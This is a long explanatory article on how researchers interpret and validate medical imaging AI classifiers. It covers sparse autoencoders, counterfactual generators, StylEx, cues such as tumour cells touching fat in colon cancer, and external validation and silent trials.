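The first term keeps the information. The second penalizes using many features at once, so each feature tends to represent something that recurs across images, such as a type of gland or a staining fault. A larger λ leaves fewer features active. Researchers then try to name each feature by looking at the images in which it is strongest. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats the results as hypotheses, which researchers should test by changing a feature and observing how the model's behaviour changes.

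Some medical studies leave out that test. For *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026), Wesp, Holland and colleagues trained autoencoders on two pretrained models' representations of 909,873 CT and MRI images. An AI model described the 100 most consistent features from each pretrained model, and a second copy of the AI model tried to pick the right description of each feature out of five. It succeeded for 83 of the features from DINOv3 and 70 of those from BiomedParse, a medical model, compared with about 20 expected from guessing.

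The team also included a model with random parameters. Some autoencoders reconstructed its representations almost as accurately as those of the trained models, but classifiers built on the resulting features identified anatomy with an AUC of at most 0.65, compared with about 0.91 for classifiers built on the trained models' original representations. Accurate reconstruction is therefore not evidence that the features are meaningful. The images showed normal anatomy, no doctor checked the descriptions, and Wesp and colleagues did not remove features to see whether a prediction changed.

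In *EXPOSE*, Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to tell apart two digitised versions of 8,141 prostate tissue samples. Because the tissue was the same, the features it relied on most had to reflect the preparation or the scanner. The team set those features to zero and trained a new classifier to predict whether the patient's cancer would return within five years. On pictures made in other ways, it did better than a classifier trained on all the features. This suggests that information about the preparation or scanner can mislead a classifier. The result doesn't show what any existing classifier relies on, because the team trained a new one after removing the features.

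Zafeiriou and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that named features can drive a prediction. Their system grades prostate cancer by its Gleason patterns, which describe how far the glands have lost their normal structure. An autoencoder represents each small patch of tissue with 2,048 features, of which about 48 are active at a time. The team then trained the autoencoder further on tissue in which three pathologists had outlined structures such as cribriform glands, which have many holes. This linked 69 features to six named structures.

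A grading network takes all 2,048 features as input. When the team set the named features for one Gleason pattern to zero, without retraining the network, between 49% and 98% of its predictions of that pattern disappeared. Removing almost anything from a network can disrupt it, so the team also zeroed 20 random sets of unnamed features, each matched to the named set in size and activity. All 20 had a smaller effect.

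The result applies to a grader built to use these features, not to an ordinary classifier explained afterwards. For the pattern least affected, about half the predictions remained, so the network must have used other evidence from the remaining features, including the 1,979 unnamed ones. Zafeiriou and colleagues also cite work showing that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points can learn different features. In their own tests, the maps for five of the six structures stayed accurate when they repeated the training, so the structures seem more stable than the individual features.

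### How a generator learns to change a prediction

A counterfactual image answers the question that a heat map leaves open, by showing what would have to be different. The input is a real image and a target score, and the output is an altered image to which the classifier gives roughly that score. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, trained networks called generators to produce such images for skin lesions. The classifier under study stayed fixed, and training rewarded the generator for meeting three goals:

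- A second network, trained to spot generated images, should not be able to tell the altered image from a real one.
- The classifier's score for the altered image should be close to the target.
- If the generator receives the altered image and the original score, it should be able to restore the original image.

The last goal discourages unnecessary changes. A high weight on this goal makes the changes too faint to see, but lowering the weight lets the generator change more at once. The team gradually reduced it from 100 to 3 after looking at the results.

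In an earlier version of the method, the second network compared the altered image only with real images that had the target score. If high-scoring photographs often contained a ruler, the generator could learn to add rulers even if they didn't affect the classifier's score. The team instead compared altered images with real images of every score, so training no longer rewarded the generator for adding a ruler unless it affected the classifier's score.

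### Five skin-lesion classifiers

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used this method to study five classifiers. DeepDerm reproduces a well-known academic system that its developers said performed at the level of dermatologists. ModelDerm 2018 is the forerunner of a product approved in Europe. Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection are phone apps. The fifth, SIIM-ISIC, is a smaller version of the model that won a 2020 competition. The team tested how well all five could tell melanomas from harmless lesions that resemble them. None performed satisfactorily on 282 photographs from Stanford clinics, the only test set that was certain not to overlap with the classifiers' training data.

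For each classifier, the team trained two generators, one on ordinary photographs and one on dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument. From each original image, the generator made one version that the classifier called benign and one that it called malignant. Comparing the two versions with each other, rather than with the original, guards against mistaking a general side effect of the generator for a cue.

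Two dermatologists, each with six years' experience, examined 960 image pairs, made from 192 originals for each of the five classifiers. They did not know which classifier a pair came from or which version was supposed to look malignant. For each pair, they judged which image looked more like melanoma and recorded every difference they noticed, at first in their own words. After each dermatologist had examined 100 pairs, the team grouped these descriptions into a list, which the dermatologists could still add to.

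| Cue | Effect on the classifiers | Do dermatologists use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Towards melanoma, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Yes |
| Irregular pigment network | Influenced DeepDerm and both apps on dermoscopic images | Yes |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually towards melanoma | Yes |
| Blue-white veil over the lesion | Influenced some classifiers, most clearly SIIM-ISIC | Yes |
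| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | Direction depended on the classifier | Not an established sign |
| Grooves in the surrounding skin | Towards benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm | Not an established sign |
| Hair on the surrounding skin | Usually towards benign on dermoscopic images | Not an established sign |
| Pinker surrounding skin | Direction depended on the classifier | Not an established sign |

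The difference the dermatologists recorded most often was a darker lesion, which they noted in most of the pairs. The classifiers therefore used the same obvious sign that doctors do. ModelDerm responded in the opposite way to dermoscopic images, perhaps because its developers had trained it only on ordinary photographs.

Some of the background cues may be indirect evidence of risk. Brown spots can reflect age or years of sun exposure, and hair and skin grooves can indicate which part of the body the picture shows. The pink tint is harder to defend as a cue because it often covered the entire image, as it would if the lighting or camera settings had changed.

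To check this cue, the team digitally shifted the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopic images and ran the classifiers on them again. Making the images pinker lowered DeepDerm's melanoma scores and raised Scanoma's, as the generated images had suggested. The largest average change was a drop of 0.17 in DeepDerm's score. The test is convincing because it changed only the colour and did not use a generator. The team could not reliably change most other cues separately, such as an irregular pigment network, so the evidence for those depends more on the generators.

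In ordinary photographs, the second most common difference was darker surrounding skin, which always went with a higher melanoma score. This difference was most frequent for SIIM-ISIC, whose training images showed only light skin. The generated images do not show whether the classifiers responded to skin tone or to lighting, because a generator can change both together. Responding to skin tone would be a direct bias, but even responding to lighting could cause bias indirectly, since many cameras reproduce dark skin less faithfully.

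How often a difference appeared is only a rough guide to how much it mattered to the classifier, because the frequency also depended on how many lesions could show the cue, which changes were easiest for the generator to make, and what the dermatologists could see. Retraining a generator produced the same kinds of difference, so they were not peculiar to one training run.

### The four steps of StylEx

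When a generator changes everything in an image at once, experts have to work out which change mattered. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2023) tries to separate the changes with StylEx, a four-step method from Google.

The team first trained a classifier and checked that it worked on new images, because explaining a classifier that had learned nothing would be useless. They aimed for an AUC of about 0.8 or more, but fell short on four of the eight tasks.

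Next, it trains a generator to rebuild images from an internal list of settings. The classifier must give each rebuilt image nearly the same score as the original, so the generator has to preserve the details that affect the score. The settings come from StyleGAN2, an image generator in which a single setting often controls one visible property.

The third step is a search through the generator's 5,952 settings for those that affect the classifier's score. The team discarded 2,048 that tended to make crude, unrealistic changes, then turned each of the others up and down in 1,000 images and counted how often the score moved by more than 0.15. It kept the settings that had an effect in enough images and pushed the score in a consistent direction. The team adjusted the cut-off by hand to leave at most around ten settings per classifier, and 42 remained across the eight tasks.

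Finally, a panel of doctors, engineers and social scientists looked at animations of 15 of the 42 cues getting stronger and weaker, and discussed what each cue was and why it might predict the label. The panel didn't have time for the rest.

| What the classifier predicted | Image | AUC | Cues that raised the score, and the panel's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cataract | Front of the eye | 0.87 | Spokes in the lens and a dimmer red reflection: known |
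| Low haemoglobin | Front of the eye | 0.79 | Fainter vessels on the white of the eye: known. Thicker eyeliner: confounded |
| High long-term blood sugar | Front of the eye | 0.70 | Paler eyelid margin: possibly new. Thinner ring around the cornea: probably confounded |
| Smoking | Retina | 0.71 | Wider veins: known |
| High blood pressure | Retina | 0.78 | Narrower arteries: known |
| Male sex | Retina | 0.94 | More visible vessels behind the retina: possibly new |
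| Abnormal X-ray | Chest | 0.97 | Enlarged heart chamber and wider central chest: known. Darker picture: probably confounded |
| Black race | Chest | 0.96 | More conspicuous bones: unresolved. Smaller upper lungs and lower collarbones: probably confounded |

A confounded cue predicts the label because both are linked to something else. Eyeliner doesn't lower haemoglobin, but women wear it more often and are more likely to have low haemoglobin. The team had also trained the classifier to predict sex, and found that adding eyeliner raised its score for "female" too. This supports the panel's explanation better than the picture alone would.

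The known signs are a check on the method. The generator was given no description of lens spokes or narrowed arteries, so finding them suggests that the method can reveal what a classifier has learned. The possibly new cues are much less certain. The panel suggested that a pale eyelid margin might reflect disease of the oil glands there, which is more common in people with diabetes, but it might also come from make-up or irritants.

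The cue for sex may help explain how a network like that of Poplin and colleagues can tell men's retinas from women's. In the StylEx images, the vessels of the choroid, the layer behind the retina, were easier to see when the classifier predicted "male". Earlier research had suggested the opposite, and the panel thought that differences in short-sightedness or eye pigment between the men and women in the data might be the reason. This was only one of six cues for sex that passed the search.

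StylEx works best on images taken in a standard way, and Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues expect it to work less well on skin photographs, whose backgrounds and lighting vary. Experts could see some of the changes StylEx produced but could not describe them.

### From explanation to trust

One expert in each field chose which cues to show the panel, partly by how clear they were and whether the change looked physiologically plausible. This favours cues that experts already recognise, so finding seven known signs among the 15 cues does not show that the classifiers mostly work as doctors do. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues let their dermatologists describe differences freely, but still warn that people may overlook patterns peculiar to a classifier. A cue that is too subtle to see or has no name will be missing from the explanation, however much the classifier depends on it.

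When a generator changes several things at once, experts may also attribute the change in the classifier's score to the wrong one. Suppose a generated image has a darker lesion and pinker skin, and the score rises from 0.20 to 0.77. Making each change separately would show how much each contributes. If the darker lesion alone gives 0.75 and the pinker skin alone gives 0.22, the lesion accounts for nearly all of the rise. It helps to change one generator setting at a time, as StylEx does, but a single setting can still control two visible properties.

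Experts can also find a convincing reason for a cue after the fact. The pale ring around the cornea and high blood sugar both usually become more common with age, so the doctors on the StylEx panel first expected a thicker ring to raise the predicted blood sugar, but it lowered the prediction. The panel then suggested that the sickest patients had left the screening programme that supplied the pictures, so the older people who remained were unusually healthy. The researchers found support for this when they plotted blood sugar and eye disease against age. Without such a check, we learn little from a panel's explanation if the panel could also have explained the opposite effect.

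A classifier can also be inaccurate even when the explanation of its decisions is plausible. Scanoma agreed most with the dermatologists, of the five skin classifiers, about which image in a pair looked more malignant, but others were better at detecting melanoma. DeGrave and colleagues traced one of Scanoma's false alarms partly to the smoothness of the skin around a harmless lesion. A classifier can use the same signs as doctors but weigh them badly, or it can use them well on most patients and rely on a shortcut for the rest.

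Explanations are more reliable for finding faults than for ruling them out. If shifting the colour of a photograph changes its melanoma score, the classifier has a weakness. But even if every cue that experts can name looks sensible, the classifier may also use cues that nobody has examined. And if a named cue is new to medicine, its effect on the classifier doesn't establish that it is related to the disease. Researchers can find that out only by measuring the cue in other patients.

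## Turning an unfamiliar cue into a tested clinical finding

A cue that doctors don't use may be a sign of disease, another way of seeing something they already measure, or an artifact of the data. Researchers can test it in steps, as they would any other proposed sign, and a failure means something different at each step.

| Step | What a failure may mean |
|---|---|
| Describe the cue | The cue is too subtle or complicated for words, or the explanation method pointed to the wrong thing |
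| Have people recognise it reliably | The description is too vague, or people can't see the cue |
| Measure it without the network | The description leaves out whatever made the cue predictive |
| Test it on new patients | The link with the disease was a coincidence or existed only at the first hospital |
| Check that it adds to known predictors | The cue is real, but doctors already have the information |
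| Look for a biological reason | Nobody understands the cue yet, so a shortcut is harder to rule out |

A pattern in colon cancer tissue has gone through all six steps.

### Tumour cells beside fat

Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, trained a network to predict from microscope slides how long patients with stage II or III colorectal cancer would survive. The labels came from recorded causes of death, and the team did not specify which tissue features mattered. They developed the network on 3,652 patients and tested it on two further groups of 1,239 and 738. All the patients were treated in Graz, Austria. The AUC for five-year survival was 0.70 in the first test group and 0.69 in the second.

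To find out what the survival network responded to, the team sorted small squares of tissue into 200 groups, using a second network trained to judge how similar images are. They measured how much of each patient's tissue fell into each group, then checked how well these amounts predicted the survival network's scores. Nine facts that doctors already record, such as the tumour's grade and depth, accounted for 18% of the variation in the scores. The 200 groups accounted for 73% to 80%, and ten of them alone accounted for about 60%.

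Three pathologists described those ten groups. One group, which was associated with lower risk scores, included out-of-focus areas of the slides. Blur can't lower a patient's risk, and this group's association with the scores was statistically significant in only one of the two sets of patients.

Squares in the highest-scoring group showed small clusters of abnormal tumour cells next to fat. The network gave these squares an average score of 2.76, against 0.97 for the next-highest group. Squares in which cancer had entered blood or lymph vessels, a known bad sign, averaged only 1.03. The team named the pattern the tumour adipose feature, after adipose tissue, or fat.

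Five people then judged whether each of 200 squares showed the feature. Three who were not tissue pathologists matched the computer's grouping on 90.0% to 95.5% of the squares, and two pathologists matched it on 87.0% and 90.5%. The two pathologists agreed with each other on 93.5%, more often than either agreed with the computer, so they may have shared a slightly different idea of the feature.

The feature predicted survival even among patients whose tumours were all in the same depth category. This suggests it was more than an indirect measure of depth, which doctors already record. Depth was a plausible explanation because a tumour usually has to grow through most of the bowel wall to reach fat.

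### Two pathologists with a microscope

The next study, *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (L’Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues, 2023), tested whether pathologists could use the feature without a computer. It used slides from 258 patients in Monza, Italy. Two pathologists studied examples of the feature and practised on other cases. They then examined every patient's slides through a microscope, without knowing the patient's outcome, and recorded the feature as absent, present in one area, present in several areas or widespread.

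The pathologists chose the same category for 72% of patients. They agreed on whether the feature was widespread for 90% of patients, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.69. L'Imperio and colleagues cite kappas of only 0.23 to 0.28 for spotting an established sign, cancer in blood or lymph vessels, on ordinary slides.

The table gives hazard ratios, adjusted for cancer stage. A hazard ratio of 2 means that, at any time during follow-up, patients with the feature died at twice the rate of those without it.

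| Tumour adipose feature | Patients | Hazard ratio, death from any cause | Hazard ratio, death from the cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 138 | 1 | 1 |
| One area | 26 | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| Several areas | 31 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Widespread | 63 | 1.87 | 2.29 |

Only widespread involvement was clearly linked to more deaths. Within four years, 54% of patients with widespread involvement had died, compared with 31% of all the others. The estimates for patients with one or several affected areas are imprecise because there were so few of these patients.

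For the main test, specified in advance, the team counted "several areas" and "widespread" together as positive. The hazard ratio was 1.55 for death from any cause and 1.86 for death from the cancer, but the latter result could have been due to chance because there were only 36 such deaths.

Widespread involvement also added information about the risk of death to what doctors already know. After the team adjusted for age, sex, stage, grade, tumour type, tumour location and cancer in the vessels, the hazard ratio was 1.79 for death from any cause and 2.19 for death from the cancer, with a confidence interval of 1.01 to 4.75 for the latter. The team could not adjust for mismatch repair status because two thirds of the patients had no recorded result for this molecular test, which L'Imperio and colleagues would like future studies to include.

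The survival figures are based on scores that the two pathologists agreed on after discussing their disagreements. A pathologist working alone, or one who had not practised with these two, might predict survival less well.

### The same pattern, found by eye

Google's *Learning from deep learning* (2023) calls this the first demonstration that medical experts can learn new prognostic features from machine learning. Other pathologists had meanwhile found much the same pattern without a network. *Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas (SARIFA)* (2021) describes tumour cells they noticed during routine diagnosis, lying in the fat at the edge of aggressive colon cancers with no reaction around them. Their definition is stricter than the network's feature because it requires at least one tumour gland, or a group of about five tumour cells, to touch fat cells directly, with no scar-like tissue or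 inflammation in between.

Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024), in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*, compared the network's feature with direct contact between tumour and fat. Of 175 squares that Wulczyn and colleagues had published as examples of the feature, 117 showed direct contact. None of 125 squares without the feature did. The team then examined 138 patients whose tumours had no direct contact with fat. The 45 who had the network's feature did not have significantly worse survival than the rest. This suggests that contact is the part of the feature that matters for survival, although a comparison with only 45 such patients could miss a moderate effect.

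Evidence for the stricter version has grown since then, including two studies from 2025 that together covered more than 3,000 patients. Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues (2026) pooled the published results in *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*. Across seven groups totalling 5,932 patients, direct contact had a hazard ratio of 1.77 for death from the cancer, with a margin of error from 1.55 to 2.01. The studies had all adjusted for known predictors, though not for the same ones. Kappas for agreement between pathologists ranged from 0.77 to 0.917.

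These results confirm the pathologists' sign more directly than the network's. A single point of contact is enough for a positive result under the stricter definition, whereas in Monza having one or several areas of the network's feature made no visible difference. Some of those areas may have had tumour cells near fat but not touching it, and the numbers were too small to rule out a real effect.

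The biological explanation is still tentative. Tumours with the network's feature had higher activity in two genes for handling fat, *FABP4* and *CD36*, and high activity in either gene was generally associated with worse survival. Cancer cells may benefit from fat supplied by neighbouring cells. But the team measured gene activity in samples that mix all types of cell, and fat cells make a lot of the FABP4 protein, so part of the difference may be due to more fat in the samples. Other studies in the 2026 review found fewer T cells, which attack tumours, in cancers that touch fat. According to the review, a weak immune response could be either a cause or a result of this contact.

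All the pooled studies were retrospective, and it isn't clear that the sign should change anyone's treatment. In one Dutch study, chemotherapy after surgery seemed to help patients more if their tumours touched fat, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### From retinal heat maps to measured differences

Poplin and colleagues found that a network could tell a man's retina from a woman's, which eye doctors could not do at the time. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) tried to find out what the difference is. They trained a network on 4,746 photographs of healthy eyes only, so that it could not rely on diseases that are more common in one sex. They then studied visualisations of its decisions and listed 14 measurable ways in which male and female retinas might differ.

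They deliberately made this list long, because heat maps show only where a cue is. But a long list makes false discoveries likely. If none of the 14 differences existed and each had a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, the chance that at least one would pass is

1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 51%

*Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (2023), an earlier version of the study, explains the solution. The team used one small set of images to shortlist differences without correcting for the number of tests, then tested the shortlist on a separate set with the correction. Nine of the 14 differences passed on the first 100 images, and five of those nine passed on 400 others.

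In the male eyes, the blood vessels had a greater total length, had more branches and nodes, and covered more of the upper outer quarter of the retina. The area around the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, was also darker. The four findings about vessels may reflect a single difference, since a longer network would tend to have more branches and cover more area. The nine differences that were not confirmed may not exist, or may be too small to detect in a few hundred images.

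Delavari and colleagues also tested whether people could learn to see the differences. Before training, 26 ophthalmologists did no better than chance at telling male from female retinas, and no better than 31 people without their expertise. After a short training session, the ophthalmologists improved by 2.6 standard deviations, a very large effect, so at least some of the information had been visible before they learned to use it.

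These experiments establish differences between eyes, but they don't directly show what the network uses. The team did not alter the vessels in a photograph to see whether the prediction changed. There may also be other cues. StylEx pointed to the vessels behind the retina, and the network in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021) was much less accurate when disease affected the fovea, the centre of sharp vision. None of the five confirmed differences specifically concerns the fovea or the vessels behind the retina.

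Delavari and colleagues discuss an earlier study that combined many retinal measurements to identify sex with 77.9% accuracy, well below the best networks. The study tested about 40 measurements on the same data without correcting for multiple comparisons, so about two could have appeared statistically significant by chance.

The confirmation also needs repeating elsewhere, because all 500 images used to test the hypotheses came from one Vancouver hospital, which had supplied about a third of the training images. The records also did not include ethnicity. The same laboratory has since trained a network to identify sex in people with diabetic retinopathy. According to VCHRI's *Specialized AI could elevate diabetes related blindness risk prevention* (2026), this time the researchers matched the men and women for ethnicity, age, blood sugar and disease severity.

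### Prostate tissue outside the cancer

The Gleason score of a prostate cancer is the sum of the grades of its two main tissue patterns. In *Automated acquisition of explainable knowledge from unannotated histopathology images* (2019), Yamamoto, Tsuzuki and colleagues looked for features that predict whether cancer will return after surgery, without asking a pathologist to annotate the slides. They used autoencoders to compress images of small pieces of tissue from 100 patients into short descriptions, then used a clustering program to reduce these to 100 features.

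Simple statistical models predicted recurrence in other patients from the amount of each feature in their slides. Recurrence meant a renewed rise in the blood level of PSA, a protein the prostate makes. The table gives the AUC for the best of the three models the team tried.

| Prediction | Gleason score | Learned features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrence within one year, same hospital | 0.744 | 0.820 | 0.842 |
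| Recurrence within five years, same hospital | 0.695 | 0.721 | 0.758 |
| Recurrence within one year, two other hospitals | 0.721 | 0.845 | 0.884 |

The learned features did better than the Gleason score every time, and the combination did best, so each contained information that the other lacked. The results from the other hospitals are the most important test, but they involved only 95 patients, and the confidence interval for the Gleason score there ran from 0.552 to 0.889.

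A specialist pathologist examined images of the highest-ranked features. Several of those associated with recurrence showed growth patterns that receive a high Gleason grade, so the method had found much of what pathologists already know. But eight of the ten leading features in patients without recurrence showed only stroma, the supporting tissue between glands, with no cancer cells. This stroma was loose, whereas stroma in the recurrence group tended to be dense. Pathologists don't normally assess stroma outside the cancer when they judge a patient's outlook.

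This cue has been tested less than the one in colon cancer. One pathologist described it, but the study did not test whether others could reliably recognise dense and loose stroma, or whether stroma alone predicts recurrence. The loose stroma looked like normal prostate, so a slide with a lot of it may just contain less cancer. Doctors also have information besides the Gleason score, such as the PSA level, which averaged 24.5 in patients whose cancer returned within a year and 11.7 in the others. Someone would need to show that stroma still predicts recurrence among patients with similar tumour sizes and PSA levels.

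### Learning a cue without a description

The ophthalmologists who learned to tell male from female retinas had a list of features to guide them, but people can also learn to recognise a pattern that nobody has described to them. Hegdé (2020), in *Deep learning can be used to train naïve, nonprofessional observers*, trained 14 adults with no medical background to find breast cancer in mammograms. The "deep learning" in the title refers to how these people learned, which was from labelled examples, much as a network does.

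Each person looked at a mammogram for as long as they liked and chose "cancer" or "no cancer". They heard a sound when they were right. They received no other information, not even a description of what cancer looks like. The images came from a collection of 632 mammograms with cancer and 632 that had looked suspicious enough for doctors to recall the patient but turned out to be benign.

Participants each trained until they reached a d′ of at least 1.35 in three consecutive rounds of 48 images. d′ is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, after both are converted to standard deviations on a bell curve. Someone who detects 75% of cancers and raises a false alarm for 25% of benign images scores 0.675 − (−0.675) = 1.35. Participants then took a test without feedback on images not used in training, and did significantly better than chance.

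The result does not show how many people could learn this, because training lasted until each person succeeded and the analysis left out people who withdrew. The task was also easier than screening, because half the images showed cancer and Hegdé chose cancers with conspicuous signs, either a mass or specks of calcium. Radiologists know both signs well, so the experiment did not test a new cue.

If researchers fail at the first step because they can't describe a network's cue, they can try teaching people to recognise it. They show people images that the network scored high and low, give feedback, and then test them on new images. If people learn to sort the images, the cue is visible even though nobody has a name for it, and their judgements can go through the remaining steps. But people might learn to recognise something that merely accompanies the cue, such as the look of one hospital's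 slides, so the test images should come from a different source.

### Cues that nobody can name

Sometimes people may not be able to see the cue at all. In *Deep learning integrates histopathology and proteogenomics at a pan-cancer level*, Wang, Hong and colleagues (2023) trained networks on slides from 657 patients with six types of cancer, partly for tasks that pathologists don't normally attempt from such slides. Pathologists who reviewed the images could see features that might separate the groups in some of these tasks, but not in others.

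A cue of the second kind can still be valid, because a pattern in tissue can go with a disease whether or not people can see it. Researchers can stop training the network and treat its score like a laboratory measurement, testing it on new patients and against known predictors. Wulczyn and colleagues did this for their whole network. Adding its score to the nine facts that doctors already record raised the AUC from 0.678 to 0.733 in one group of patients and from 0.683 to 0.721 in the other. But their 200 groups of tissue left 20% to 27% of the variation in the scores unexplained. Some of that variation may reflect features of the cancer that nobody has described, and some may come from effects like blur.

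Molecular measurements can help to tell these apart. Wang and colleagues had gene and protein data from tissue right next to the sample on each slide, and searched for combinations of image features and molecules that rise and fall together. One combination grouped cancers of the lung with cancers of the lining of the womb. Its molecules are involved in moving cilia, the tiny hairs that line both organs, and pathologists found cells with fine projections in the highest-scoring images. People could see this feature, but the same search could link an invisible one to a process in the tissue. With thousands of genes to compare, some links will arise by chance, so researchers also need to confirm them in new patients.

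Naming a cue still has practical advantages. Abels and colleagues suggest that once developers identify a cue, they could write a simpler program that measures only that cue, which clinicians might accept more readily. A pathologist can check its result by looking at the slide. If the cue is unnamed, nobody can tell from a single image that the score is wrong, and a change of scanner or stain could alter the scores unnoticed.

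## Testing in new hospitals and in trials

Researchers can test whether a classifier works on new patients even if they don't understand the cues it uses. They can try it on images kept out of training, on images from other hospitals, on current patients whose doctors don't see the results, and in a randomised trial.

| Test | What is new | Failure it can reveal | Failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
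| Held-out images from the same source | Patients | Memorisation of the training images | Shortcuts that work at that source |
| External validation | Patients, hospital and often equipment | Shortcuts peculiar to the original hospital | Shortcuts found everywhere, such as chest drains |
| Silent run | Current patients, machines and computer systems | Changed equipment or a badly set threshold | Mistakes in how staff use the results |
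| Randomised trial | Staff who act on the results | Harm through the way people use the tool | Rare or slow harms, and later changes to the software |

A held-out test exposes memorisation only if each patient's images are all in the training set or all in the test set. Otherwise the network may recognise a patient from training and repeat the diagnosis.

External validation means testing a fixed classifier on patients from places that supplied no training data. It can expose a network that relies on recognising which hospital an image came from, like the one that seemed to detect pneumonia well. The classifier must stay fixed because a team that adjusts it after seeing the results has in effect trained it on the new patients.

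### How much accuracy drops at a new hospital

Most classifiers do worse on data from other sources, usually by a little but sometimes by a lot. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, a 2022 review, reports that 81% of 86 algorithms lost accuracy. The drop was at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 for 49% of the 86, and at least 0.10 for 24%. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, also from 2022, reports an average drop of 6% across 77 studies, with a range from a 4% gain to a 44% loss.

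More recent reviews report similar results. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) found a median drop in AUC of about 0.03, but only six studies met its criteria. For models that predict a genetic mutation in brain tumours from MRI scans, *Machine learning in neuroimaging for predicting H3K27M mutations in diffuse midline gliomas* (2026) gives a pooled AUC of 0.91 in internal tests and 0.88 in external ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The drop can be much larger in single studies. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* (2025), every model lost accuracy on outside images, and the AUC fell by an average of 0.12.

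Newer models don't necessarily perform better at new hospitals. *Imaging-Based AI for Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Esophageal Cancer* (2026) reviews models that use scans to predict whether treatment before surgery has eliminated oesophageal cancer. Between 2019 and 2026, the AUC rose slightly in internal tests but fell in external ones.

A small average drop can also hide a large drop in specificity. One of the six studies that Suleman and colleagues reviewed used older trauma patients to test a network that detects neck fractures. Its sensitivity barely changed (85% internally and 86% externally), but its specificity fell from 94% to 70%. Among 1,000 patients without a fracture, that would raise false alarms from 60 to 300. This was the weakest study in the review, with 50 fracture patients and 50 others chosen for comparison. Specificity rose in two of the three other studies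 that reported it and fell by one percentage point in the third.

Even a modest drop in performance on outside data can erase a classifier's lead over experts. The prostate network described earlier led the radiologists by 0.05 in AUC, and about half of the 86 algorithms in the 2022 review lost at least that much on outside data. The experts may also find another hospital's images harder, so a fair test gives them and the classifier the same outside images.

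Many developers never validate their models externally. Marconi and Cabitza (2025) report that fewer than 4% of machine-learning studies in leading medical informatics journals include external validation. Suleman and colleagues screened 318 papers and rejected 211 for lacking it. Even when developers do validate externally, the data may not represent ordinary patients. *Systematic scoping review of external validation studies of AI pathology models* (2025) found 22 such studies for lung cancer and lists small or unrepresentative datasets among their weaknesses.

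### Groups that an average can hide

Suppose a team tests a classifier on 1,000 patients, 900 from a large group and 100 from a small one.

| | Large group | Small group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Diseased patients detected | 162 | 8 | 170 |
| Healthy patients | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Healthy patients correctly cleared | 684 | 76 | 760 |
| **Accuracy** | 94% | 84% | 93% |
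| **Sensitivity** | 90% | 40% | 85% |

The classifier misses 12 of the 20 diseased patients in the small group, despite an overall accuracy of 93%. Its accuracy within that group is still 84%, because most of the group's patients are healthy and the classifier clears nearly all of them.

The team should also check calibration, which means whether the scores match the actual risks. If a classifier is well calibrated, 10% of the patients who get a score of 0.10 have the disease. Suppose 200 patients get that score, and 18 of the 180 from the large group (10%) and 6 of the 20 from the small group (30%) have the disease. Overall, 24 of the 200 (12%) have it, so the scores look nearly right, but a doctor who relies on them will greatly underestimate the risk in the small group. The AUC might not reveal this, because it depends only on ranking.

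*Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026) describes a study that found such a gap in software for outlining skin lesions. The software scored 0.904 on light skin and 0.744 on dark skin, where 1 means perfect overlap with the reference outline.

Finding such a gap, or ruling one out, takes many patients. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a newer version of the mammography system that McKinney and colleagues had studied. They used past mammograms from 115,973 British women, with 39 months of follow-up. The system's sensitivity was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first person to read each mammogram, and its specificity was 94.3%, compared with 95.2%.

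The team found no consistent sign that the system was worse for any ethnic or income group. But the 1,132 women of mixed ethnicity had only 21 cancers among them, and the system's sensitivity in this group was 4.8 percentage points lower than the human reader's, a difference of one cancer. Kelly and colleagues estimate that a reliable comparison needs 150 to 200 cancers found at screening in each group, or about 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. They also left out women who did not return for their next screening, which may have removed some of the women with the poorest access to care.

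In another of their checks, the system flagged 25.0% of the women whose cancer came to light between screenings. Among the women it flagged, it marked the correct breast 88.0% of the time but the exact lesion only 58.1% of the time. When it did not mark the exact lesion, it was right to flag the woman but may have been responding to something other than the tumour.

### A silent run in London

In a silent run, a classifier analyses current patients' images at the hospital where it would be used. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines this as testing that doesn't affect patients' care. Staff can't see the results, so a badly set threshold does no harm.

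Kelly and colleagues ran their system silently at 12 London screening sites on 9,266 women, starting in November 2023. They had used older mammograms to set the threshold separately for the two services that ran these sites. After about two weeks, they found the system would have recalled far more women than the human readers did, so they raised the threshold.

| Share of women recalled | Service 1 | Service 2 |
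|---|---|---|
| System, original threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First human reader, same weeks | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| System, new threshold | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| First human reader, same weeks | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The team wanted the system to recall at most 2 percentage points more women than the first reader. With the new threshold, the system stayed within this limit at one service but not at the other.

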